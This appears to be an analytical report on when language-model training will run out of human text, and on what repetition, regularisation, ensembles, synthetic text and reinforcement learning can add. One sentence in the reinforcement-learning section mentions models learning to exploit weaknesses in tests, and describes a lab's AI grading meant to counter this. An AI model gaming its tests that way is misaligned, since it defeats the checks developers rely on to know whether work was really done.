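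Not all web text is worth training on. Some researchers have judged that developers could use 10% to 40% of what remains after removing duplicates without much loss of performance. The evidence for that range is thin. In one of the two experiments they cite, filtering removed only about 30% of the text. In the other, keeping 10% of the original text gave the best results.

Developers can also train on the same text more than once. Earlier experiments suggested that repetition could be worth as much as having 3 to 15 times the text. Villalobos and colleagues lowered the upper limit to 5, because reaching 15 would take many inefficient passes. The adjustments for filtering and repetition nearly cancel out. With the geometric midpoints of both ranges, the effective data comes to

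510 trillion × 0.2 × 3.9 ≈ 400 trillion tokens.

Epoch AI's summary of the paper puts the effective stock at 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% interval of 100 to 1,000 trillion. The paper's charts show about 400 trillion in 2028. Growth of 7% a year, a rate Epoch AI uses elsewhere, would explain the difference.

These estimates have changed a lot before. The 2022 version estimated that only about 10 trillion tokens of high-quality text existed and predicted that developers would use it all by 2024. It assumed that about half of a good dataset had to come from books, scientific papers and similar sources. Later experiments showed that models could learn better from carefully filtered web text than from such datasets, which raised the estimate about fivefold. Allowing for training on the same text more than once raised it another two- to fivefold. Together these changes moved the forecast date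 from 2024 to 2028.

### When would one run use it all?

Turning the formula around gives the largest compute-optimal run that a given amount of text supports:

C = 6D²/20 = 0.3 × D².

For 400 trillion tokens, this is 4.8 × 10²⁸ FLOP, which matches the 5 × 10²⁸ that Villalobos and colleagues report. The next table shows when training compute would reach the limit for several stocks, starting from Grok 4 in July 2025.

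| Effective data (trillion tokens) | Largest run (FLOP) | Date at 4× growth a year | Date at 2.5× growth a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3 × 10²⁷ | Late 2026 | Mid-2027 |
| 300 | 2.7 × 10²⁸ | Mid-2028 | Late 2029 |
| 400 | 4.8 × 10²⁸ | Late 2028 | Mid-2030 |
| 1,000 | 3 × 10²⁹ | Early 2030 | Mid-2032 |

Twice as much text supports four times as much compute, so if compute grows fourfold a year, doubling the stock of text delays the date by only one year. A threefold error in the estimate of the stock would move the date by about 19 months, so the date is less uncertain than the stock.

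The median of 2028 has held up, though partly by luck. The historical projection reaches 400 trillion tokens in 2028, but the compute-based projection reaches it only in about 2030. Training compute has since exceeded the forecast used in the compute-based projection, and extrapolating fourfold growth from Grok 4 moves the date back to late 2028.

These dates assume 20 tokens per parameter. If a developer trains on k times that ratio, a fixed stock supports only

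C = 0.3 × D²/k.

Villalobos and colleagues considered k = 5 reasonable, based on Epoch AI's profit model from the previous section. If doubling the price cuts demand by slightly more than half, the most profitable ratio is close to 20:1. If doubling the price cuts demand to a quarter, fivefold overtraining is most profitable. When demand is even more sensitive to both price and quality, the most profitable k reaches about 100 at 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

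With k = 5, they report that the stock would run out about a year earlier, at around 6 × 10²⁷ FLOP. The formula gives 9.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP for 400 trillion tokens. Their figure corresponds to about 316 trillion tokens, which is 21% less, and they don't explain the difference. The earlier date can explain only part of it, because the stock grows by at most 10% a year. They may have used a lower stock, since the 300 trillion tokens in Epoch AI's summary would give 5.4 × 10²⁷ FLOP. If compute grows fourfold a year, it would take only about four months to go from 6 × 10²⁷ to 9.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

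With k = 100, the stock of data would have run out in 2025, because a training run the size of Grok 4's would need about 408 trillion tokens. No developer has reported using anywhere near that many.

Mixture-of-experts models have a similar effect. If they need two to six times as many tokens per active parameter as dense models, as the experiments in the previous section suggest, 400 trillion tokens are enough for only 8 × 10²⁷ to 2.4 × 10²⁸ FLOP. That brings the date forward by 6 to 15 months. Epoch AI left this effect out of its August 2024 analysis because scaling laws for sparse models were poorly understood, but noted that sparsity could lower the limit at least tenfold. Since many of the largest open models are now sparse, I think a central forecast should include this effect.

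Reinforcement learning would make the stock of human text last longer, because the model writes most of the text it learns from. If half of a run's compute goes into reinforcement learning, only the other half needs human text, and the stock lasts six months longer if compute grows fourfold a year. A larger share would extend that further. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* also argues that compute can keep growing while the human-written part of the data grows much more slowly. It concludes that human text might run out by 2030 but that training data as a whole won't.

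Even then, running out of text would not stop developers from training larger models. With 400 trillion tokens instead of 816 trillion, a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would have about 5 tokens per parameter. By the refitted loss formula, this shortfall is equivalent to needing only 19% more compute. From that date, additional compute would bring less improvement than it would with unlimited text.

### Private text

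The web also contains a lot of text that search engines can't reach. Villalobos and colleagues estimated the amount on closed platforms by extrapolating from a few large ones. Facebook, for example, has about 100 trillion tokens of posts and comments and receives 3.6% of web traffic. If text is proportional to traffic, the total is about 3,000 trillion tokens. The same calculation for Reddit gives only 140 trillion. Combining four platforms, they estimated 760 trillion and expected this to be accurate only to within a factor of ten.

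Messaging apps may hold another quadrillion tokens (1,000 trillion). Meta's apps alone handled 100 billion messages a day in 2020, which the team converted into 165 trillion tokens a year. That figure should be about 260 trillion, because they multiplied the number of words by 0.8 when they should have divided. They estimated that private text could bring the total to 3 quadrillion tokens and delay the shortage by about a year and a half.

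They doubted that developers would get to use much of it. Training on private messages would seriously violate users' privacy and probably lead to lawsuits. Social media posts are also likely to be worse training material than web pages, and competing companies control the different platforms.

Paying people to write more wouldn't help much either. Ten million people typing 40 words a minute for eight hours every day would produce about 70 trillion words a year, at a cost of hundreds of billions of dollars.

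### Images and video

Epoch AI's August 2024 analysis added images, video and audio. It started with 500 trillion tokens of text on the indexed web, about 30 times as much as the largest known training datasets at the time. Training a model with 30 times the parameters on 30 times the text would take 900 times the compute, or about 8 × 10²⁸ FLOP. The analysts also expected the stock of text to grow 50% by 2030.

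They then estimated that the internet holds around 10 trillion images and 10 trillion seconds of video. Deciding how much text an image is worth is harder. One model, Chameleon, turns each image into 1,024 tokens, but researchers have built an encoder that needs only 32. The analysts counted those 32 as 22 text tokens, because each one comes from a smaller vocabulary and so carries less information. At 22 tokens for each image and each second of video, images and video add about 440 trillion tokens, nearly as much as the text. Audio adds perhaps 50 to 100 trillion.

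After allowing for filtering, repetition and growth, they arrived at 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens by 2030, enough for runs of 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² FLOP. This is an 80% interval. (Elsewhere in the same analysis, the range is 450 trillion to 23 quadrillion, which fits the compute figures better.)

The range is so wide because the estimate multiplies several uncertain numbers. Epoch AI illustrated the upper end like this:

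- The indexed web holds 2 quadrillion tokens of text.
- There are 40 trillion images and seconds of video, worth 100 tokens each, which adds 4 quadrillion.
- The total of 6 quadrillion doubles by 2030.
- Filtering removes 80%, leaving 2.4 quadrillion.
- Developers train on the rest ten times, which makes 24 quadrillion.

Converting tokens to compute then squares the uncertainty, so a fiftyfold range of data becomes a range of about 3,000-fold in compute.

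The geometric midpoint of the wider range is about 3.2 quadrillion tokens, enough for 3 × 10³⁰ FLOP, so data didn't lower Epoch AI's overall estimate of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP. Public text alone supports only about a quarter of that estimate. The forecast therefore assumes that developers can fill much of the gap with images and video, or will accept fewer tokens per parameter.

It is uncertain how well images and video can replace text. Some experiments found that training on speech and text together improved results, but Epoch AI thought there was too little research to be sure that other kinds of data would help language models. At the time, models that handled both images and text were still trained mostly on text, with images making up 10% to 40% of the data.

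Even the amount of video is uncertain. Villalobos and colleagues put it at 1,350 trillion tokens, about six times as much as the later analysis. They divided YouTube's total by its 7% share of internet traffic, while the later analysis assumed that YouTube has most of the world's online video. They also seem to have made an arithmetic mistake, since the inputs they describe give about 4,300 trillion. They still concluded that images and video would not change the forecast much. Scientific data from genomics and astronomy could add far more, perhaps 10¹⁸ tokens, but it is highly repetitive and nobody knows whether it would improve a language model.

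### Comparison with reported datasets

So far the largest disclosed datasets have grown about as fast as projected. Meta trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens in April 2024, and Alibaba trained Qwen3 on 36 trillion a year later, a 2.4-fold increase. The historical projection for 2025 is 24 trillion, so Qwen3's dataset was somewhat larger than projected. Datasets would grow from 36 trillion to 400 trillion tokens by the beginning of 2028 if they kept growing 2.4-fold a year, or by autumn 2028 if they doubled every year.

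There is less evidence of growth since then. The historical projection gives 58 trillion tokens for 2026. But Epoch AI's list of training datasets, which runs to August 2025, gives 16 trillion for Kimi K2 and 23 trillion for GLM 4.5, and the developer of Trinity Large reported 17 trillion in 2026. These open models were trained with far less compute than the largest closed ones, so they don't show whether datasets at the frontier have stopped growing.

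The list's figure of 150 trillion tokens for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b would change the conclusion if it were reliable. But the list gives only 23 trillion for the smaller gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI released on the same day. The larger number looks like it was calculated from estimated compute and active parameters, so I would not treat it as a reported dataset size.

Growth rates for datasets also vary with the models and period covered. The same list gives 3.7-fold a year for language models, while *AI in 2030* gives 2.7-fold for recent general-purpose models. If compute grew fourfold a year, data growth of 2.7-fold would raise tokens per parameter about 1.8-fold a year, and data growth of 3.7-fold would raise them about 3.4-fold. Neither rate could continue for long without making models very small for their compute.

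Llama 4 Behemoth gives a rough check on the assumption of fivefold overtraining. Epoch AI lists it at 5.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP and 30 trillion tokens. The 20:1 rule gives about 13 trillion tokens for that compute, so Meta used 2.3 times as much text, which corresponds to k ≈ 5. If xAI had trained Grok 4 with the same fivefold overtraining and used all its compute for pre-training, it would have needed about 90 trillion tokens, nearly a quarter of the effective stock. xAI has not disclosed how many tokens it used.

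### Access to the web

More recent figures for Common Crawl are consistent with the 2024 estimate. According to *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026), the archive has grown to over 300 billion pages, adds 3 to 5 billion a month and probably contains more than 100 trillion tokens. Many of those pages are new copies of old ones, so distinct text grows more slowly than the page count.

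Developers may not be able to use all the data that exists. *Common Corpus* (2025), which describes a dataset built to avoid copyright problems, reports that many rightholders now block AI training through technical measures or legal terms, and that web text is becoming harder to acquire and use. It doesn't give a figure for how much text developers have lost. The law is also unsettled. *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (2026) describes a growing number of lawsuits over training on text, code and images, partly about whether such training is fair use.

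In 2024 Epoch AI thought copyright was unlikely to reduce the total data supply much, because individual authors would struggle to prove that a developer had used their work and large publishers could sell licences, as The Atlantic, TIME and Vox Media had done. It expected restrictions to affect books and reputable news sites most, so developers might lose more quality than quantity. Even if they lost half of the effective stock, the shortage would come only a year earlier if compute grew fourfold each year.

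The effect would be far greater if developers could use only text that is out of copyright or openly licensed. *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025) collected 8 terabytes of such text from 30 sources. At 4 bytes per token, that is about 2 trillion tokens, enough for a compute-optimal run of 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP without repeating data. This is about 1/400 of the estimated training compute for Grok 4.

Old books would add little. *Institutional Books 1.0* (2025) describes 983,004 public-domain volumes from Harvard Library, which contain 242 billion tokens. Supplying 400 trillion tokens would take about 1.6 billion books of the same average length.

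## What can extra compute achieve when fresh data runs short?

A developer with no new text can still lower the loss by training a larger model, but the gains shrink quickly because the dataset limits how low the loss can go. Repeating the text lowers that limit. By the best-known estimate, training on a dataset four times is about as useful as training once on 3.7 times as much text, which lets a developer use roughly 14 times as much compute efficiently. Stronger regularisation, synthetic text and reinforcement learning may make even more compute useful, but most of the evidence comes from models far smaller than those at the frontier.

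### The floor set by a fixed dataset

In the loss formula L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β, a larger model reduces only the size penalty, A/N^α. With D fixed, the loss therefore approaches E + B/D^β.

Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, fitted the formula to results for C4, a large collection of filtered web text, and got

L = 1.87 + 521/N^0.353 + 1,488/D^0.353.

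For 100 billion tokens, the best balance is a model with 5.1 billion parameters, which makes each penalty 0.196. The next table shows what happens if the developer uses extra compute to train a larger model once on the same text. The last column gives the increase in compute needed to reach the same loss if the text grows along with the model.

| Compute | Parameters | Loss | Equivalent increase with enough text |
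|---|---|---|---|
| 1× | 5.1 billion | 2.262 | 1× |
| 10× | 51 billion | 2.153 | 6.3× |
| 100× | 510 billion | 2.104 | 18× |
| 1,000× | 5.1 trillion | 2.083 | 32× |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | 2.066 | 51× |

When fresh text runs short, the first tenfold increase in compute still achieves as much as a 6.3-fold increase would with enough text. The second tenfold increase achieves only as much as a further 2.9-fold increase would, and the third only as much as a further 1.7-fold increase. An infinitely large model would remove the penalty for limited model size but not the equal penalty for limited data, so it would halve the part of the loss that training can reduce.

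Ordinary training may not get close to this floor, because the formula leaves out overfitting. A model overfits when it learns quirks of its training text that don't carry over, so its loss on new text rises. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) trained models of different sizes on 200 million tokens and chose the best number of epochs for each. With standard settings, a 1.4-billion-parameter model did worse than a 600-million-parameter one.

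### Repeating the text

Muennighoff and colleagues trained more than 400 models to measure how much repeated text helps. The models had 10 million to 9 billion parameters and trained on up to 900 billion total tokens, for up to 1,500 epochs. Some experiments fixed the amount of unique text and varied the model size and number of epochs, while others fixed the compute and varied how much of the text was unique.

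Repeating data for up to about four epochs did little harm. A model with 8.7 billion parameters trained for four epochs on 44 billion tokens ended with a loss only 0.5% higher than one trained on 178 billion different tokens. On 19 language tasks, models with 4.2 billion parameters showed no significant difference in performance when data was repeated for up to about four epochs.

To turn this into a formula, the team assumed that a token loses a fixed fraction of its remaining value each time the model sees it again. The values of successive epochs then form a geometric series, whose sum is approximately

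D′ = U + U × R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*)).

Here D′ is the effective data, U is the number of unique tokens and R is the number of epochs after the first. The constant R* sets how quickly repeated text loses value, and 182 of the runs gave a value of 15.4. For four epochs R is 3, so

D′ = U × (1 + 15.4 × (1 − e^(−3/15.4))) ≈ 3.73U.

Four passes over 100 billion tokens are therefore worth about 373 billion fresh tokens, 93% of the 400 billion that the model processes.

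| Epochs | Effective data | Average value of a repeated token |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.97U | 97% |
| 4 | 3.73U | 91% |
| 8 | 6.6U | 80% |
| 16 | 10.6U | 64% |
| 40 | 15.2U | 36% |
| Unlimited | 16.4U | 0% |

Balanced compute grows with the square of the data, so 3.73 times the effective data supports about 14 times the compute. This gain does not postpone the exhaustion date given earlier, because the estimated usable stock of 400 trillion tokens already includes a factor of about 3.9 for repetition.

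Developers could repeat text more often than that, with less benefit per token. In *Slowdown After 2028*, Nesov calculates that a very sparse model trained with 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP would need 1,400 trillion tokens, which a developer might supply by repeating 100 trillion tokens 14 times. By the formula above, that would be worth about 980 trillion fresh tokens. One reader replied that a dataset of many trillions of tokens already contains many different explanations of the same ideas, so repeating it may help less than repeating a small one. The experiments used far less text, so their results can't show whether this is true.

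### When repetition starts to do harm

In the formula of Muennighoff and colleagues, extra epochs can become worthless but never harmful. Real models sometimes got worse, and the team left out runs it had identified as outliers for this reason. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, instead count every repeated token as fresh and add a separate penalty for overfitting. Its simplest form is

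P × R × N/U,

where P is a fitted constant. The penalty grows with the number of repetitions and with the size of the model relative to its unique text.

Muennighoff's team recommended putting slightly more of any extra compute into epochs than into model size, but a fuller version of the Lovelace law implies that larger models and fewer epochs are better once compute is plentiful. Lovelace's team compared the settings predicted by each law for 500 million unique tokens and 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. These were 950 million parameters and seven epochs under Muennighoff's law, and 2.2 billion parameters and three epochs under the new one. The larger model reached a perplexity (e raised to the power of the loss, so lower is better) of 17.7, against 19.3 for the smaller one. The experiments behind the new law covered models of up to 1 billion parameters and 6 billion unique tokens.

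*What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* (Chai and Xiong, 2026) helps explain why studies disagree about how many epochs large models tolerate. On a fixed set of 1 billion tokens, the best number of epochs fell from about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to about 4 for one with 2 billion. When the unique text grew in proportion to the model, the best number on web text stayed near four at every size from 23 million to 1.2 billion parameters. Frontier developers can keep growing their datasets with their models as long as they can find more text. Once they have used all of it, each larger model should repeat it fewer times.

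They also found that, for models with up to 20 tokens per parameter, repeated tokens were worth half as much as fresh ones on average after four or five epochs. Five epochs would then be worth about 3 times the unique text, compared with 4.5 times in Muennighoff's formula. The difference in loss is small, because near the best ratio of tokens to parameters, even a large change in the number of tokens barely changes the loss. For models with 300 tokens per parameter, the average value of repeated tokens fell to half only after about ten epochs, so overtrained models tolerate more repetition.

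With 500 million unique tokens, the fitted formula predicts the lowest loss for a model with 164 million parameters trained for 5.3 epochs. That takes roughly 40 times the compute of the best single pass over the data. Within the tested range, using more compute than this increased the loss. The experiments used no weight decay or dropout, two common protections against overfitting, so better training settings could move this limit.

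The effect of repeating data also depends on the order and type of text. When Chai and Xiong repeated each part of the dataset several times in a row instead of going through the whole dataset each time, the loss rose by up to 0.46 bits per byte. Code was less suited to repetition than ordinary web text. On web pages, with 2.5 unique tokens per parameter, training for twelve epochs gave better results than training for one, but on GitHub code it gave worse results.

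### Regularisation and ensembles

Regularisation means discouraging a model from fitting its training text too closely. Weight decay does this by pulling every parameter slightly towards zero at each training step. Kim and colleagues found that their largest models needed about 30 times the usual weight decay. With it, larger models kept improving on the same 200 million tokens. Lovelace and colleagues similarly found that ten times the usual weight decay cut their overfitting penalty by about 70%.

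Kim's team then trained several models separately on the same text and averaged their predictions. Such a group is called an ensemble. Its members start from different random parameters and see the text in a different order, so they may learn different patterns. The team estimated the lowest loss each method could reach with unlimited compute, and how much more text standard training would need to match it:

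| Method | Estimated lowest loss | Equivalent increase in text |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training, best size and number of epochs | 3.75 | 1× |
| Strong weight decay, unlimited model size | 3.43 | 2.29× |
| Ensemble, unlimited number and size of models | 3.17 | 5.17× |

The last two rows are extrapolations, but models the team trained came fairly close. Using a single model with 1.4 billion parameters was equivalent to having 2.09 times as much text, and using an ensemble of five such models was equivalent to having 3.75 times as much. These gains are in addition to those from repeating data, because the standard method already used the best number of epochs.

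An ensemble saves text but takes much more compute to train. The team's rule for choosing epochs implies 16 passes for each of the five models, or about 1.3 × 10²⁰ FLOP in total. A balanced single pass over 200 million tokens takes about 1.2 × 10¹⁶ FLOP, roughly a ten-thousandth as much. Running all five models for every user would also take more compute, but distillation can avoid most of that increase. The team trained one model of 300 million parameters on the original text and text from an ensemble of eight models that size, and the single model kept 83% of the ensemble's improvement.

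If a 3.75-fold gain also held for the whole stock of usable text, the result would match that of a balanced run with 14 times the compute, equivalent to nearly two years of growth at fourfold a year. The team found similar gains at up to 1.6 billion tokens, and its fitted curves suggest that they persist with more data. But the usable stock is around 100 trillion tokens before repetition, about 60,000 times the largest dataset tested, so a forecast shouldn't rely on the full gain.

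In a test closer to normal practice, Kim's team took Llama 3.2 3B, a finished model, and trained it further on 4 billion tokens of mathematical text. An ensemble of eight such models averaged 40.6% on three mathematics tests, compared with 39.2% for a single model trained on all 73 billion tokens of the same collection. Part of the gain came from better training settings, which the team did not apply to the single model. Even so, the result suggests these methods may be useful first in specialised fields where text is already scarce.

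### Diffusion models on repeated text

An ordinary language model learns to predict the same next tokens from the same preceding text each time it trains on a passage. A masked diffusion model learns to restore a random selection of hidden tokens, so its task changes with each pass over the passage. This should keep repeated text useful for more passes.

*Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (2025) compared diffusion and autoregressive models trained on repeated text. Autoregressive models were better near the compute-optimal point but soon began to overfit. With enough compute, diffusion models reached a lower loss and did better on other tasks. The paper also gives a formula for the compute at which diffusion models overtake autoregressive ones. *Destruction is a General Strategy to Learn Generation* (2026) describes related experiments by Ni and colleagues, in which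 diffusion models overtook later when there was more or better text and earlier when the models were larger.

However, *What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?* (2025) attributes most of the advantage to the random hiding of tokens, so diffusion itself may not be the main reason. In its experiments, ordinary models did as well as diffusion models or better when they used weight decay and dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a model during training. Comparing diffusion models with a poorly regularised ordinary model will therefore overstate the benefit of diffusion.

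Developers can also hide tokens during training without changing the type of model. In *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) added a second task to ordinary training: predicting the next token with some of the earlier ones hidden. They estimate that this is equivalent to having about 1.3 times as much unique text, enough to support 1.7 times the compute. *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) studies similar changes that keep the model's design and left-to-right generation. This approach looks easier than switching to diffusion, which needs more tokens when text is plentiful.

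### Synthetic text and what it costs

A developer can also have a model write new training text. Epoch AI speculated in 2024 that this could increase the data supply substantially. But generating the text also takes compute, and for a large model the amount can approach that used for training.

Roberts, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints*, studied rewrites, in which a model turns an existing document into a tutorial, a table or some other form. The rewriting model reads and writes at the usual 2 FLOP per parameter per token. If M is its number of parameters and F is the share of the training text that it rewrites, the total compute is

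6 × N × D + 4 × M × F × D.

If the rewriting model is as large as the new model and rewrites the whole dataset, generating the text takes two-thirds as much compute as training on it. If the developer discards a third of the rewrites as poor, generation takes as much compute as training.

Rewriting with a small model takes far less compute. The largest model in the study had 22 billion parameters and trained on a mixture with 32% rewrites from a 1.7-billion-parameter model, so generation took less than 2% of the total compute. The method in *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026) also includes training the generator, and producing the text took 27% of the total compute for a 400-million-parameter model and 19% for a 1.1-billion-parameter model.

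### Does synthetic text help or harm?

The best-known danger of synthetic text is model collapse. Models trained on the output of earlier models can lose the rarer patterns of human writing, and their quality can fall. The evidence suggests that the risk depends on the kind of synthetic text and how much human text stays in the mixture.

Meta's *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) trained more than 1,000 models on different mixtures of data. At larger data budgets, models trained on one-third rephrased text and two-thirds web text reached the same loss 5 to 10 times faster than models trained on web text alone. Training only on rephrased text was no faster than training on web text. Rephrased text caused no decline in quality, but mixtures with newly generated textbook-style text showed the pattern expected from model collapse. The study covers only one round of training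 on synthetic text, so it can't rule out a slower decline over several generations of models.

A speed-up also doesn't by itself show that synthetic text can replace human text, because the rewriting model may add knowledge from its own training data. The first set of experiments by Roberts and colleagues has this problem. Their largest run used 10²² FLOP and reached an average loss of 0.983 bits per byte, compared with 1.061 for the same model without rewrites. Much of the improvement was on code, and the rewriting model had trained on much more code. On C4's English web text, the loss was practically unchanged.

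Their other experiments are a better test because the rewriting model brought in no outside information. It was the same size as the new model and was trained on the same 5 billion tokens of natural text. For a model with 3 billion parameters, repeating the natural text made the loss worse after three epochs. Adding rewrites gave a lower loss than the best run on natural text alone, at every size from 550 million to 3 billion parameters. So models can get more out of a fixed dataset by rewriting it.

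Kim and colleagues found something similar when they used a 300-million-parameter model to generate text for training a new model of the same size. The new model trained on both the generated and the original text and did better than the first. The researchers suggest that this works like an ensemble of the two models.

Synthetic data that barely resembles human writing looks less promising. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) tested training a model on such data first, to teach it useful patterns before it was trained on language. With 10¹⁸ FLOP and 100 million tokens of natural text, repeating the natural text worked as well as or better than including this first phase, for the same total compute.

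Synthetic text therefore seems to raise the amount of compute a developer can use efficiently, but these results don't establish by how much for a frontier run. Meta's 5- to 10-fold speed-up measures how quickly training reaches a given loss, not how much training a fixed stock of human text can support. Roberts's experiments test a fixed stock, but only one of 5 billion tokens. The best share of rewritten text in those experiments rose with compute, which suggests that the method will remain useful as runs get larger.

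### How reinforcement learning uses compute

In reinforcement learning, the model writes most of its own training text, so a single task can use a lot of compute. The model can attempt the task many times, and each attempt may involve hours of programming or searching.

*MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a report from the Chinese company Xiaomi, describes training in which the model made 16 attempts at each of 1,568 tasks per step, producing 2.7 to 3.7 billion tokens. One step took about 10²¹ FLOP for the larger model, MiMo-V2.6-Pro, which has 42 billion active parameters, at 8 FLOP per active parameter per token. Pre-training the same model with that much compute would use up about 4 billion tokens of text.

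Developers need suitable tasks instead. Each task requires an environment in which the model can act, such as a software project with its files and tools, and a reliable way to judge the result. It also has to be the right difficulty. If all 16 attempts at a task succeed or all fail, comparing them provides no training signal, so Xiaomi's system discards the task for that step. As models improve, more of the old tasks become too easy and developers have to make harder ones.

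Judging the attempts can also be difficult. A program may pass its tests without properly solving the problem, and a model can learn to exploit weaknesses in the tests. Xiaomi therefore used other AI agents to compare solutions that had all passed. This grading accounted for 12.7% of the cost of reinforcement learning for MiMo-V2.6-Pro, while generating the attempts and training on them accounted for about 44% each.

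### How long do the returns last?

Xiaomi spent $2.6 million on reinforcement learning for MiMo-V2.6-Pro. During the training, the model's score on DeepSWE, a programming benchmark, rose from 58.4 to 72.6. A smaller model's score rose from 48.7 to 65.7 for $0.9 million. Both scores improved steadily with spending.

There may still be a ceiling. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) found that success rates follow an S-shaped curve:

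P(C) = P₀ + (P_max − P₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^b).

P₀ is the starting success rate, P_max is the ceiling, C_mid is the compute that gives half the possible gain, and b sets the steepness. If b is 1, going from half the gain to 90% of it takes nine times as much compute, and going from 90% to 99% takes a further 11-fold increase. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) reports that the experiments used more than 400,000 GPU-hours. A large mixture-of-experts model needed a sixth of the reinforcement-learning compute to match a dense model with 8 billion parameters. Better pre-trained models therefore seem to gain more from reinforcement learning, which makes it a poor substitute for pre-training.

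Other researchers describe the gains with a straight line, in which every doubling of compute adds the same amount. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) found that both curves fit the measured results almost perfectly. Both also accurately predicted mathematics scores at up to twice the compute used for fitting, but their predictions for coding and planning were less reliable. In pre-training, by contrast, researchers have predicted losses across a 300-fold increase in compute. Nobody can yet tell from these reinforcement learning curves whether more training will keep improving results at ten or a hundred times today's scale.

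### Does reinforcement learning create new abilities?

In *Slowdown After 2028*, Nesov suspects that current reinforcement learning methods mostly draw out abilities that a model already gained in pre-training. If so, a shortage of text would eventually limit reinforcement learning as well.

Nesov's main evidence comes from experiments that measured pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. Models did better after reinforcement learning when given few attempts, but the original models overtook them at somewhere between 8 and 400 attempts, depending on the benchmark. Longer training did not raise this crossing point, and sometimes lowered it. Nesov also points out that only 1,000 worked examples could bring a model close to the level of models trained with reinforcement learning, which suggests that much of the ability was already there.

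Xiaomi's results weaken this doubt somewhat, since scores kept rising through a large and varied training programme. But the company reported the average over three attempts, and the original model might have solved many of the same tasks given hundreds of attempts. A direct test would repeat the pass@k comparison on a model trained with far more reinforcement learning than the runs Nesov cites, which lasted only 150 to 450 steps. He accepts that more compute might change the result, as it did for AlphaZero, which learned board games by playing against itself.

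Drawing out existing abilities can also matter more than the pass@k results suggest. If a task has 50 steps that all have to go right, a model that gets each step right 90% of the time will finish the task about once in 200 attempts. At 99% per step, it will finish 60% of the time. In practice, the improvement looks like a new ability, even if the model could already do every step.

If reinforcement learning takes a share s of a run's compute, the same text supports a run 1/(1 − s) times as large as pre-training alone. At $2 per H100-hour and 35% utilisation, pre-training MiMo-V2.6-Pro on its 30 trillion tokens would have cost around $12 million, so reinforcement learning made up nearly a fifth of the total and the run was about 1.2 times as large. A share of nine-tenths would make it ten times as large. How useful that compute would be depends on whether developers can produce enough tasks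 of the right difficulty and how much a model can still learn from them once its pre-training has stopped improving.
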